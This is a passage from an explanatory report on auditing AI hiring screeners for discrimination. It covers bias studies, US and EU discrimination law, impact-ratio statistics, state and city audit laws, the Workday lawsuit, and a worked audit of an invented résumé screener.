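Tests on real applicants measure something different. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed the names from about 10,000 real applications and had nine general-purpose models score them. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median. Each model's lowest impact ratio by race was between 0.64 and 0.81. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of White candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, so its lowest ratio was 59.3/76.6, or 0.77.

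Names can't have caused these gaps, but differences in experience or other cues in the résumés could have, and the study doesn't separate the two. The study therefore doesn't contradict a name test whose results favour Black candidates. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and they report a lowest ratio of 0.96 for its own model, so an independent replication would be useful.

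The choice of comparison group also affects the result. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with and without names. A Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate a higher score with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name. A test that only compares names with each other will miss an effect that all the names share.

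An average can also hide opposite biases. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against each of 16 projects in France. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Names made little difference on average, but qualities such as skills and experience affected the scores more in some groups than in others. A model like this could favour women among junior candidates and men among senior ones, and still show almost no overall gap.

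### Interpreting disagreements

For the invented screener, the same disagreement can have several explanations.

| Results | Possible explanations | What the results don't show |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors link engineering with men, but matched pairs get equal recommendations | The decision doesn't use the association, or a name is too weak a signal to trigger it | That the screener would treat women fairly under another prompt |
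| Word vectors look neutral, but matched pairs get different recommendations | The word lists miss the relevant association, or the model reacts to something else, such as rare names | That the training text is free of bias |
| Recommendations are equal, but steering along a gender direction reverses them | The model can respond to the direction but normally doesn't, or the steering pushes it outside its normal range | That gender affects real applicants |
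| Summaries credit women with less initiative, but recommendations are equal | The model's recommendation doesn't depend on its summary | That a recruiter who reads the summaries will treat women and men equally |
| Matched pairs get equal recommendations, but the screener advances fewer of the women who apply | Qualifications differ, or the model reacts to cues that the pairs didn't include | Whether the screener discriminates |
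| Group averages are equal, but changing the name often changes the result | The model is unstable, or opposite biases cancel out | That each applicant gets consistent treatment |

The third row is the pattern that Tripathy and Buckmann found for race in mortgage decisions.

Agreement between techniques can also mislead if they share a weakness. Suppose an auditor uses the same rare Black names in a WEAT and in matched pairs, and both show a disadvantage. The rarity of the names could explain both results, so the second test would add little evidence of racial bias. Repeating both tests with equally common names would help separate the effect of rarity from racial bias.

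## What discrimination law asks an audit to show

The invented screener might treat matched pairs alike but advance a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. In American law, the first result is relevant to a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The second is relevant to a claim of disparate impact, which means using a neutral practice that excludes one group more than another without a sufficient business reason. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

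### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Both American claims arise under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination. Disparate treatment requires intent, so the applicant has to show that the employer acted because of the trait. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described the usual causal test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes, which is also how matched pairs work. A gap between matched pairs is strong evidence that a name affected the recommendation, but weaker evidence of intent, because courts haven't settled when a model's behaviour counts as the employer's intent. An employer that learned of the gap and kept using the screener would find it harder to deny intent.

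A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised the claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and the company couldn't show that they predicted job performance. Congress wrote the claim into Title VII in 1991. The applicant first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, such as a gap in selection rates. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. Even if that defence succeeds, the applicant can win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

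Fair results later in the process don't excuse an unfair early stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a written test had excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates for promotion. The employer argued that it had still promoted enough Black candidates in the end, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. For the same reason, the invented employer couldn't defend its screener by showing that its recruiters later hire as many women as men.

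Title VII also protects members of majority groups, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that they don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. This matters because most recent chatbots in the tests by Gao and colleagues favoured Black and female names. If a screener rejected a White man because of his race or sex, he would have the same claim as anyone else.

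### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under European Union (EU) law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a trait such as sex or ethnic origin. The applicant doesn't have to prove intent, and with few exceptions the employer can't justify the treatment. A consistent gap between matched pairs is therefore stronger evidence in the EU than in the United States.

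Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend the criterion if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest direct or indirect discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

A neutral-looking criterion can also be direct discrimination if it is inseparable from a protected trait. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. A court would more likely treat a screener that marks down softball players as indirect discrimination, even if every applicant who mentioned softball happened to be a woman, because men can play softball too.

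The table shows how the four techniques relate to these claims. It lists output metrics for matched pairs and for real applicants separately because they are used to answer different questions.

| Evidence | Disparate treatment or direct discrimination | Disparate impact or indirect discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Output metrics on matched pairs | The most direct evidence that a trait changed the result | Little, because equal treatment of names doesn't show how real applicants fare |
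| Output metrics on real applicants | Weak alone, because qualifications may differ | The usual starting point |
| Framing axes | Relevant if summaries describe equally qualified people differently and recruiters rely on them | Relevant only if the descriptions lower a group's selection rate |
| Interpretability | An intervention can show that group information changes the decision. A probe can't | May identify the cue behind a gap, or a less discriminatory alternative |
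| Word-embedding analysis | Almost none, unless the system ranks people by those vectors | Almost none, with the same exception |

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate *s*<sub>g</sub> by the rate of the most-selected group, *s*<sub>max</sub>:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. It is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve attention, and Title VII itself contains no such threshold. A significance test then checks whether chance could explain the gap. The standard one pools the two groups to get an overall selection rate *p̂*, then divides the gap by its standard error:

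$$z=\frac{s_{\max}-s_g}{\text{standard error}},\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_{\max}}+\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n_g}}$$

Here *n* is the number of applicants in each group. A *z* of at least 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold.

The two checks can disagree. Suppose half of the invented screener's 20,000 applicants are women, and it advances 1,800 women and 2,200 men. The ratio is 18% / 22%, or 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule, but *z* is about 7.1, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. With ten applicants per group, of whom three women and four men advance, the ratio is 0.75 and fails the rule, but *z* is 0.47, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

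The ratio is also insensitive to differences in rejection rates when nearly everyone advances. If 98% of men and 90% of women advance, the ratio is 0.92, although the screener rejects women five times as often as men.

### When two jobs cancel out

Suppose the employer uses its screener for warehouse and finance jobs, each with 100 female and 100 male applicants. (These figures are invented.)

| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio | *z* |
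|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 | 55 | 0.73, against women | 2.12 |
| Finance | 50 | 35 | 0.70, against men | 2.15 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The screener fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, with a significant gap in each, even though the combined figures look fair because 45% of each group advances overall. Its preference for women in finance does not help a woman who wants a warehouse job.

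Testing each job separately means running more tests. The p-values here are about 0.034 and 0.032, so neither gap would be significant after a Bonferroni correction, but both would be under the Benjamini–Hochberg method. An auditor should choose the correction method before seeing the results. Combining data is still reasonable for the same job at several sites, where each site may have too few applicants to detect a gap.

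### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened between 2018 and 2022 with software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random players, then used the model to decide whether to recommend each applicant. The study is relevant to how the invented screener's results from different jobs are combined, but it isn't evidence of how a language model treats names, because the pymetrics software didn't read résumés and wasn't a language model.

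Researchers at pymetrics had already reported that the combined results raised no concern under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from the combined data, then tested every position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

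| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models for those positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have succeeded. For Asian applicants the figure was 29,320. These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model before use and the games contain no obvious signals of race.

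The test compares each group with whichever group did best, which makes large gaps somewhat more likely by chance. The correction for the number of positions doesn't remove this effect. But chance can't easily explain why adverse impact was about twenty times as common for Black applicants as for White ones.

About 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Many also lived outside the United States, so the study applies an American standard to some decisions that American law wouldn't cover. The researchers also couldn't measure who would have done the jobs well, or whether a fairer model would have worked equally well. The disparities they found could justify an investigation, but they don't prove that 156 employers broke the law.

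The study also found that 4% of the people who applied for ten positions were recommended for none, a higher rate than if the decisions had been independent. Other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found that the rate of rejection everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. Discrimination law mostly doesn't address the harm of being rejected everywhere, because it generally judges each employer separately, and the people whom one vendor's models reject everywhere may have no protected trait in common.

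### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool and calculated its impact ratios within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

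The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The combinations would show when a screener disadvantages Black men and White women even though its averages by race and by sex are equal. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the law doesn't require figures for age or disability.

The rules also allow the kind of pooling that hides opposite gaps. The city's example combines several employers' data into one table, and under its guidance those employers need not have used the tool for the same type of job. An auditor could therefore combine the invented employer's warehouse and finance data and report a ratio of 1.00.

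Tools that give scores raise another problem. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever pass mark the employer uses. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20, of whom 5 are women. The official impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. (These figures are invented.)

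The audit law doesn't require an employer to act on a poor result, though general discrimination law still applies. The audit law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If recruiters weigh the screener's recommendation equally with their own reading of the résumé, the employer can argue that the audit law doesn't apply.

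Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 published audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Companies without a published audit may still be complying, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and not all of them hire in New York.

Enforcement has done little to clarify this. In a December 2025 audit, the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's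 recommendations.

### Colorado, California and other states

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required employers and developers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement in April 2026, and the governor signed a replacement the following month (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It contains no general duty to test for bias. An employer must tell applicants that it uses an automated tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, describe the tool's role in the decision. The applicant can correct inaccurate data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the underlying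 evidence and not simply defer to the tool.

The law divides fault for unlawful discrimination between the employer and the developer, and voids contract terms that shift liability for one party's conduct to the other. Complying with its notice rules is not a defence to a discrimination claim. A legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

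Colorado exempts tools that only summarise information for a person to review and make no recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. New York City's law covers only "simplified output" such as a score or recommendation. The invented employer might therefore avoid both laws by keeping the screener's summaries and dropping its recommendations. Summaries that call men decisive and women supportive could affect whom the recruiter chooses, but no impact ratio would measure the summaries. General discrimination law would still cover the final decisions.

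Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since October 2025, don't require bias testing, but they make evidence of testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone sues. A court can consider the quality, scope and date of the tests, their results and what the employer did about them. Employers therefore have a reason to test despite the risk of finding bias, because not testing can also count against them. The rules require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They also define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected trait, which could include membership of a women's softball team.

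Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI, according to a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 bars employers from citing AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Colorado's new law contains much the same rule, although Mills (2026) calls Connecticut's the strictest liability provision of any state in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

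### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American lawsuit will test how these principles apply to a software vendor. In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to process job applications. He says employers using it rejected him more than 100 times, often within minutes. In 2024 the court allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

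In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters there. She also allowed a claim that the software treats signs such as employment gaps as proxies for disability, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications. Even if that is true, it wouldn't settle a disparate-impact claim, because a qualification can exclude one group more than another.

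The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case. In November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three tools, and that each customer decides which to switch on and how to configure them. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

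Pooling results made the vendor look better in the pymetrics data. In *Mobley*, by contrast, the applicants want to combine results from thousands of jobs and the vendor wants to separate them. Both positions have some merit, because a shared tool can produce a common harm and still behave differently from job to job.

In an earlier ruling, from May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data because Workday's attorneys had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). An employer therefore can't assume that a vendor's internal tests will be available in a dispute, and should arrange its own tests or secure access to the vendor's by contract.

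### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Its provider must examine the training and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule, so a provider has to justify its own choice of test.

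Auditors need to know applicants' ethnicity to measure ethnic disparities, but European privacy law normally makes this data hard to collect. The EU AI Act permits providers to process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

These duties fall mainly on the provider, while an employer that uses the system has to monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it and tell applicants about it. But an employer that adapts a general-purpose model for screening résumés can become the provider. The invented employer, which trained its model further on its recruiters' decisions, would probably count as one.

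Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues give. The European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring systems. The existing bans on direct and indirect discrimination apply in the meantime.

### The dispute over disparate impact

The American federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases the lowest priority (Executive Order 14281), and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, later told its staff to close them. Neither step changed the statute, so applicants can still sue. Some states have strengthened their own disparate-impact law. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted detailed rules that cover automated hiring tools, and New York State added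 disparate-impact claims to its human rights law.

The order argues that disparate-impact liability treats unequal outcomes as proof of discrimination even when nobody discriminated, and pushes employers towards balancing their workforce by race. Groups can differ in training and experience for reasons that no employer controls. An employer that fears a lawsuit may adjust its selections to get an acceptable ratio, and some applicants would then be rejected because of their race. Proving that a requirement is necessary can also be expensive, particularly for a small company.

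Supporters reply that a gap only requires the employer to justify its practice, and that without this rule a pointless requirement could keep excluding people indefinitely. Intent is also hard to prove when a person decides, and harder when a model made the recommendation. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, the models' written reasons never mentioned race, even where changing the name reversed the decision.

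Since 1991 Title VII has limited the balancing that critics fear by prohibiting employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. The method of Zhao and colleagues, which changes a model's least certain labels until the totals reach a target ratio, would be risky for a hiring tool in the United States. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court also ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates did well. But it accepted that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. The invented employer would be safer comparing prompts and models before using them than changing results after seeing who had passed.

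The two sides disagree most about who should bear the burden of an unexplained gap, such as the one Anzenberg and colleagues found when GPT-4o scored real applications. If applicants have to prove the cause, they will usually fail, because they can't inspect the model or see the other applications. The employer has the applications and chose the tool. The case for making the employer explain the gap is therefore stronger for a language model than for a simple requirement such as a diploma, whose effects an outsider can study. This argument supports a duty to investigate and justify the gap, but not a fixed quota.

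## Carrying out an audit with all four techniques

An auditor of the hypothetical résumé screener can check for bias first in the training text, then in the embeddings, and then in the recommendations and summaries. If those outputs fail, or pass in a way that might not last, the auditor can look inside the model. The remaining steps are to correct the screener, test it again and monitor it after release. The auditor should choose the groups and thresholds before running any test, because someone who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a combination that the screener passes.

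### Choices to make before testing

The auditor first writes down which decision to test, which groups to compare, and what would count as harm. Here the decision is the recommendation to advance or reject an applicant, and the auditor tests each job separately. The groups are women and men, though a full audit would add race and combinations of race and gender. Both harm in allocation and harm in description count.

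Suppose the screener fails if matched pairs show a gap of 1 percentage point or more, or if any job has an impact ratio below 0.8 and a significant gap. It also fails if its summaries use a trait word significantly more often for one gender. (These thresholds and all the screener's results below are invented.)

The 1-point threshold determines how many pairs the audit needs. If a share *q* of the pairs get different decisions, and *g* is the smallest gap worth detecting, the number of pairs is roughly

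$$n\approx\frac{7.8\,q}{g^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo, about 6% of pairs received different answers. At that rate, detecting a 1-point gap takes about 4,700 pairs, and a 2-point gap takes a quarter as many.

The design of a test can affect its result as much as bias does, according to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). For example, *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions and found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose. The screener avoids that problem by reading one résumé at a time, but the auditor should still choose a few variations of the employer's prompt in advance and report all the results.

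The audit also has to check whether the screener recognises a good candidate, since a program that picked applicants at random would treat women and men alike. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) proposes tests with a known right answer, which measure accuracy and fairness together. People who know the job should agree with that answer. For *Can AI Judge You?*, fifteen experts checked that the résumés in each pair ranked as intended on qualifications.

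Finally, the auditor sets aside half of the test résumés, which have different names and gender cues from the other half, and doesn't use them until after the correction.

### Testing the text, the embeddings and the outputs

Suppose the employer's training files include many reference letters like those in the FrameAxis example, which scored 0.22 for men and 0.10 for women on the incapable–capable axis. The auditor replaces the names and pronouns, scores all the letters and resamples whole letters to check whether the gap could be due to chance. A gap that remains suggests which words to look for in the summaries, but it doesn't show that the screener treats anyone unfairly. In the employer's files, only women listed softball, so softball is worth testing as a cue.

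A WEAT with eight words per list, instead of the two in the earlier example, can produce a p-value as low as 1/12,870. Even a clear result would be stronger evidence about the employer's files than about the screener. An auditor with little time can skip this test unless the employer also ranks résumés by cosine similarity.

The output tests matter most. Suppose they give these results:

| Test | Men | Women | Result |
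|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs, only the name changed | Favoured in 140 pairs | Favoured in 130 pairs | Gap of 0.2 points, pass |
| 5,000 pairs, name and softball changed | Favoured in 400 pairs | Favoured in 150 pairs | Gap of 5 points, fail |
| 1,000 pairs of summaries, "decisive" | 60 summaries | 30 summaries | Odds ratio of 2.06, fail |
| All real applicants | 22% advanced | 18% advanced | Impact ratio of 0.82 |
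| Warehouse applicants | 55% advanced | 40% advanced | Impact ratio of 0.73, fail |
| Finance applicants | 35% advanced | 50% advanced | Impact ratio of 0.70, fail |

An audit that changed only names would not have flagged the screener. This fits the earlier attribution example, in which a woman's name and her softball line each hid the other's effect.

The auditor should check every part of the summaries. *Bias in the Tails* warns that someone could misuse its method by auditing only the factual sentences, which stay stable when the name changes, and ignoring the assessment, where the bias is concentrated.

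### Finding the cause and choosing a correction

The second row of results has two possible causes. The screener may infer gender from softball and mark down women, or it may have learned to mark down softball itself. The auditor can distinguish between them without access to the model's weights by adding softball to men's résumés. If the men's scores fall as much as the women's, the screener is probably marking down softball itself, and the employer can remove hobbies from the input or retrain on reweighted data.

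If the men's scores hardly change, gender is the more likely cause, and the auditor can use the model's activations to help confirm it. The auditor builds a gender direction from résumés that differ only in name, then checks whether mentioning softball shifts the activations along that direction. If moving the activations back to the midpoint closes the gap, affine concept editing is a reasonable correction. Unlike removing hobbies, it might also correct for cues nobody has listed, such as a women's college.

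It's best to try one correction at a time, because combining them doesn't always help. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) compared nine single corrections and 50 combinations on classifiers for tabular data. In several cases, adding more corrections widened the accuracy gap between groups.

The auditor needs fresh tests because the best result from several attempts is partly luck. Suppose twelve versions of an edit all leave a true gap of 1 point, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points. The best of the twelve will, on average, appear to leave a gap of about 0.2 points. Testing the chosen version on the reserved résumés gives a result that isn't skewed by the luck that got it chosen. If it fails there and the auditor tries another version, the auditor needs new résumés for the next final test.

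The final test should include different gender cues and the résumés with known right answers. It should also check whether the summaries still use the right pronouns and what share of applicants the model advances, since affine concept editing made one hiring model much more lenient.

After release, the screener handles about 1,700 applicants a month. At a selection rate of 20%, the standard error of the monthly gap between women and men is about 2 percentage points, so only gaps of 4 points or more would stand out. Using quarterly figures reduces the standard error to 1.1 points. Twelve monthly tests at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so monitoring needs a stricter threshold. Matched pairs don't depend on the number of applicants, and the employer should rerun them whenever the model or prompt changes.

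### What to do with each pattern of results

In this table, "internals fail" means that changing gender information inside the model changes recommendations, at a strength comparable to stating the applicant's gender.

| Pattern | Action |
|---|---|
| Outputs pass, internals fail | Test résumés with stronger gender cues and other likely prompts. Allow use only with the tested prompt until those tests pass |
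| Embeddings fail, outputs pass | Leave the screener alone, but don't use those vectors to search or rank résumés |
| Training text fails, outputs pass | Keep the screener and correct the text before the next retraining |
| Name-only pairs pass, pairs with several cues fail | Find the cue responsible, then remove it or edit the model |
| Matched pairs pass, but real applicants' selection rates differ | Compare equally qualified applicants and check whether the job needs each requirement |
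| Recommendations pass, summaries fail | Limit the summaries to facts or withhold them from recruiters until they pass |
| Outputs fail, internals pass | Correct or withdraw the screener anyway, because the internal tests may have missed the cause |
| Decisions change when the same résumé runs twice | Make the screener more stable before interpreting small gaps |
| Everything passes | Release it with monitoring, and list the groups and jobs that the audit didn't cover |

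When tests disagree, output tests get the most weight because outputs affect applicants directly. A failed embedding or activation test justifies more output tests, but it seldom justifies changing a screener whose outputs pass.

### Outputs, weights and training data

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to a model's outputs black-box access and access to its weights and activations white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers training data, documents and logs. External auditors of the most advanced models often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

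With outputs alone, the auditor can run matched pairs, score summaries on framing axes and compare selection rates. The employer can respond by changing the prompt, removing cues from the input or switching models. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should have at least this access, because it provides concrete evidence about the system itself. That evidence holds only for inputs like those in the test, so the paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice.

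With the weights, the auditor can also use probes and steering, and the developer can edit the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that auditors can retrain the model and search for inputs that make it fail. But white-box access usually doesn't include the training data. Without it, the auditor can't score the training text on framing axes or discover that only women listed softball. The invented employer has its own recruiters' files but not the text its model was first trained on.

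*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that access also does little good without enough data and computing power. The 10,000 pairs in the invented audit require 20,000 runs of the screener, and testing three prompts raises that to 60,000. Choosing the inputs carefully can reduce the number. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses a small model to help decide which examples to send to the system under audit. In a test where GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from their biographies, this method estimated the gap between groups precisely with fewer queries than the simpler methods it was compared with.

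### Applicants whose group is unknown

Testers can use matched pairs without demographic data about real people, because they choose the names and other cues. Calculating selection rates by group requires that data, which many applicants don't provide.

Suppose 2,000 of the screener's 20,000 applicants don't state their gender, and it advances 400 of them. Among the rest, it advances 1,620 of 9,000 women and 1,980 of 9,000 men, so women's selection rate is 0.82 times men's. If everyone it advanced in the unknown group were a woman and everyone it rejected were a man, women's overall selection rate would be 1.15 times men's. In the opposite case, it would be 0.60 times men's. With gender missing for only 10% of applicants, the audit can't rule out a serious disadvantage for either gender.

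Information from elsewhere can narrow the range. If the employer knows that exactly half of all applicants are women, the limits become 0.68 and 1.02. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops this approach for data held in separate places by finding all the combinations that fit the known totals.

Many auditors guess a person's group from a name or address. Suppose a name-based guess is right for 90% of women and 90% of men, and its mistakes are unrelated to qualifications. True selection rates of 18% and 22% would then appear as 18.4% and 21.6%, shrinking the gap from 4 points to 3.2. Errors in guessing race are harder to correct for because they often depend on where people live and how much they earn. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) shows that using guessed race in a regression mixes the effects of different groups, so it isn't a neutral substitute for real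 data. The paper suggests using a trusted third party or linking records in a way that protects privacy.

The employer's best option is probably to ask applicants to volunteer their demographic data, store the answers where neither recruiters nor the screener can see them, and report the limits for missing data. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adds a check for audits that recommend a correction. The auditor compares how often missing data change the recommendation with how often repeating the audit on complete data changes it.

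### What three real audits tested

None of these three audits used all four techniques, and none used framing axes.

| Technique | UK Financial Conduct Authority | Barcelona Activa | Per-decision method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-embedding analysis | WEAT, analogies and direct bias, before and after hard debiasing | None | None |
| Framing axes | None | None | None |
| Interpretability | A classifier on the word vectors | None | None |
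| Output metrics | None | Selection rates by stage, group and year | Changed inputs and impact ratios |

In *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025) tested six sets of word vectors, including word2vec, GloVe and BERT, for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK. They applied hard debiasing for gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and social class in turn. A simple classifier could still recover words' old associations with over 77% accuracy in every case and 92% for gender in GloVe.

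Debiasing also increased the number of biased analogies from 85 to 197 out of 570. Much of this increase may come from the method. With one set of debiased vectors, the answer to ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor people was "unemployed", one of the pilot's seed words for social class. Hard debiasing removes the class direction from neutral words but not from the seed words, so the answer to an analogy that goes from "rich" to "poor" will tend to be a seed word.

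The seed words also weaken one of the WEAT results. Five of the six sets of vectors linked social class with wealth, but the seed pairs for class included rich–poor and wealthy–unwealthy, which nearly guarantees such a link. Dwyer and colleagues didn't test any finished product, so the pilot doesn't show whether the biases affected customers. The FCA presents the pilot as research rather than guidance for firms.

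Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, took the opposite approach and examined only outcomes. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, uses software called TalentClue to search for candidates. Its staff review the results and send shortlists to employers. The audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which isn't a significant difference. The gaps appeared in shortlisting:

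| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results would have missed these gaps. That is true of hiring, but an overall check of shortlisting would have revealed a gap between men and women of about 6.5 percentage points in 2017, when the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates. The stronger lesson is that audits should test every stage, especially since the agency doesn't systematically record what employers do with its shortlists.

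By 2022 the gap had fallen to 1.3 points, but the shortlisting rate had also halved, to about 9%, which tends to shrink the gap by itself. If the groups were about the same size, though, the ratio of women's rate to men's rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87, so women's relative position improved. The audit found no record of retraining or deliberate correction to explain the change, which is a good reason for monitoring.

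The audit couldn't determine what caused the gaps. The vendor didn't reveal how TalentClue ranks candidates, and the data didn't include their qualifications. The software also lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so. Matched pairs could have tested the software separately from the staff.

Some of the findings about small groups need caution. The same person can appear in many pairings, so the 285 entries for non-binary candidates may represent far fewer people. The audit also reports that 0.077% of candidates from outside the EU reached employers and gives the size of that group as 242, but 0.077% of 242 is less than one person.

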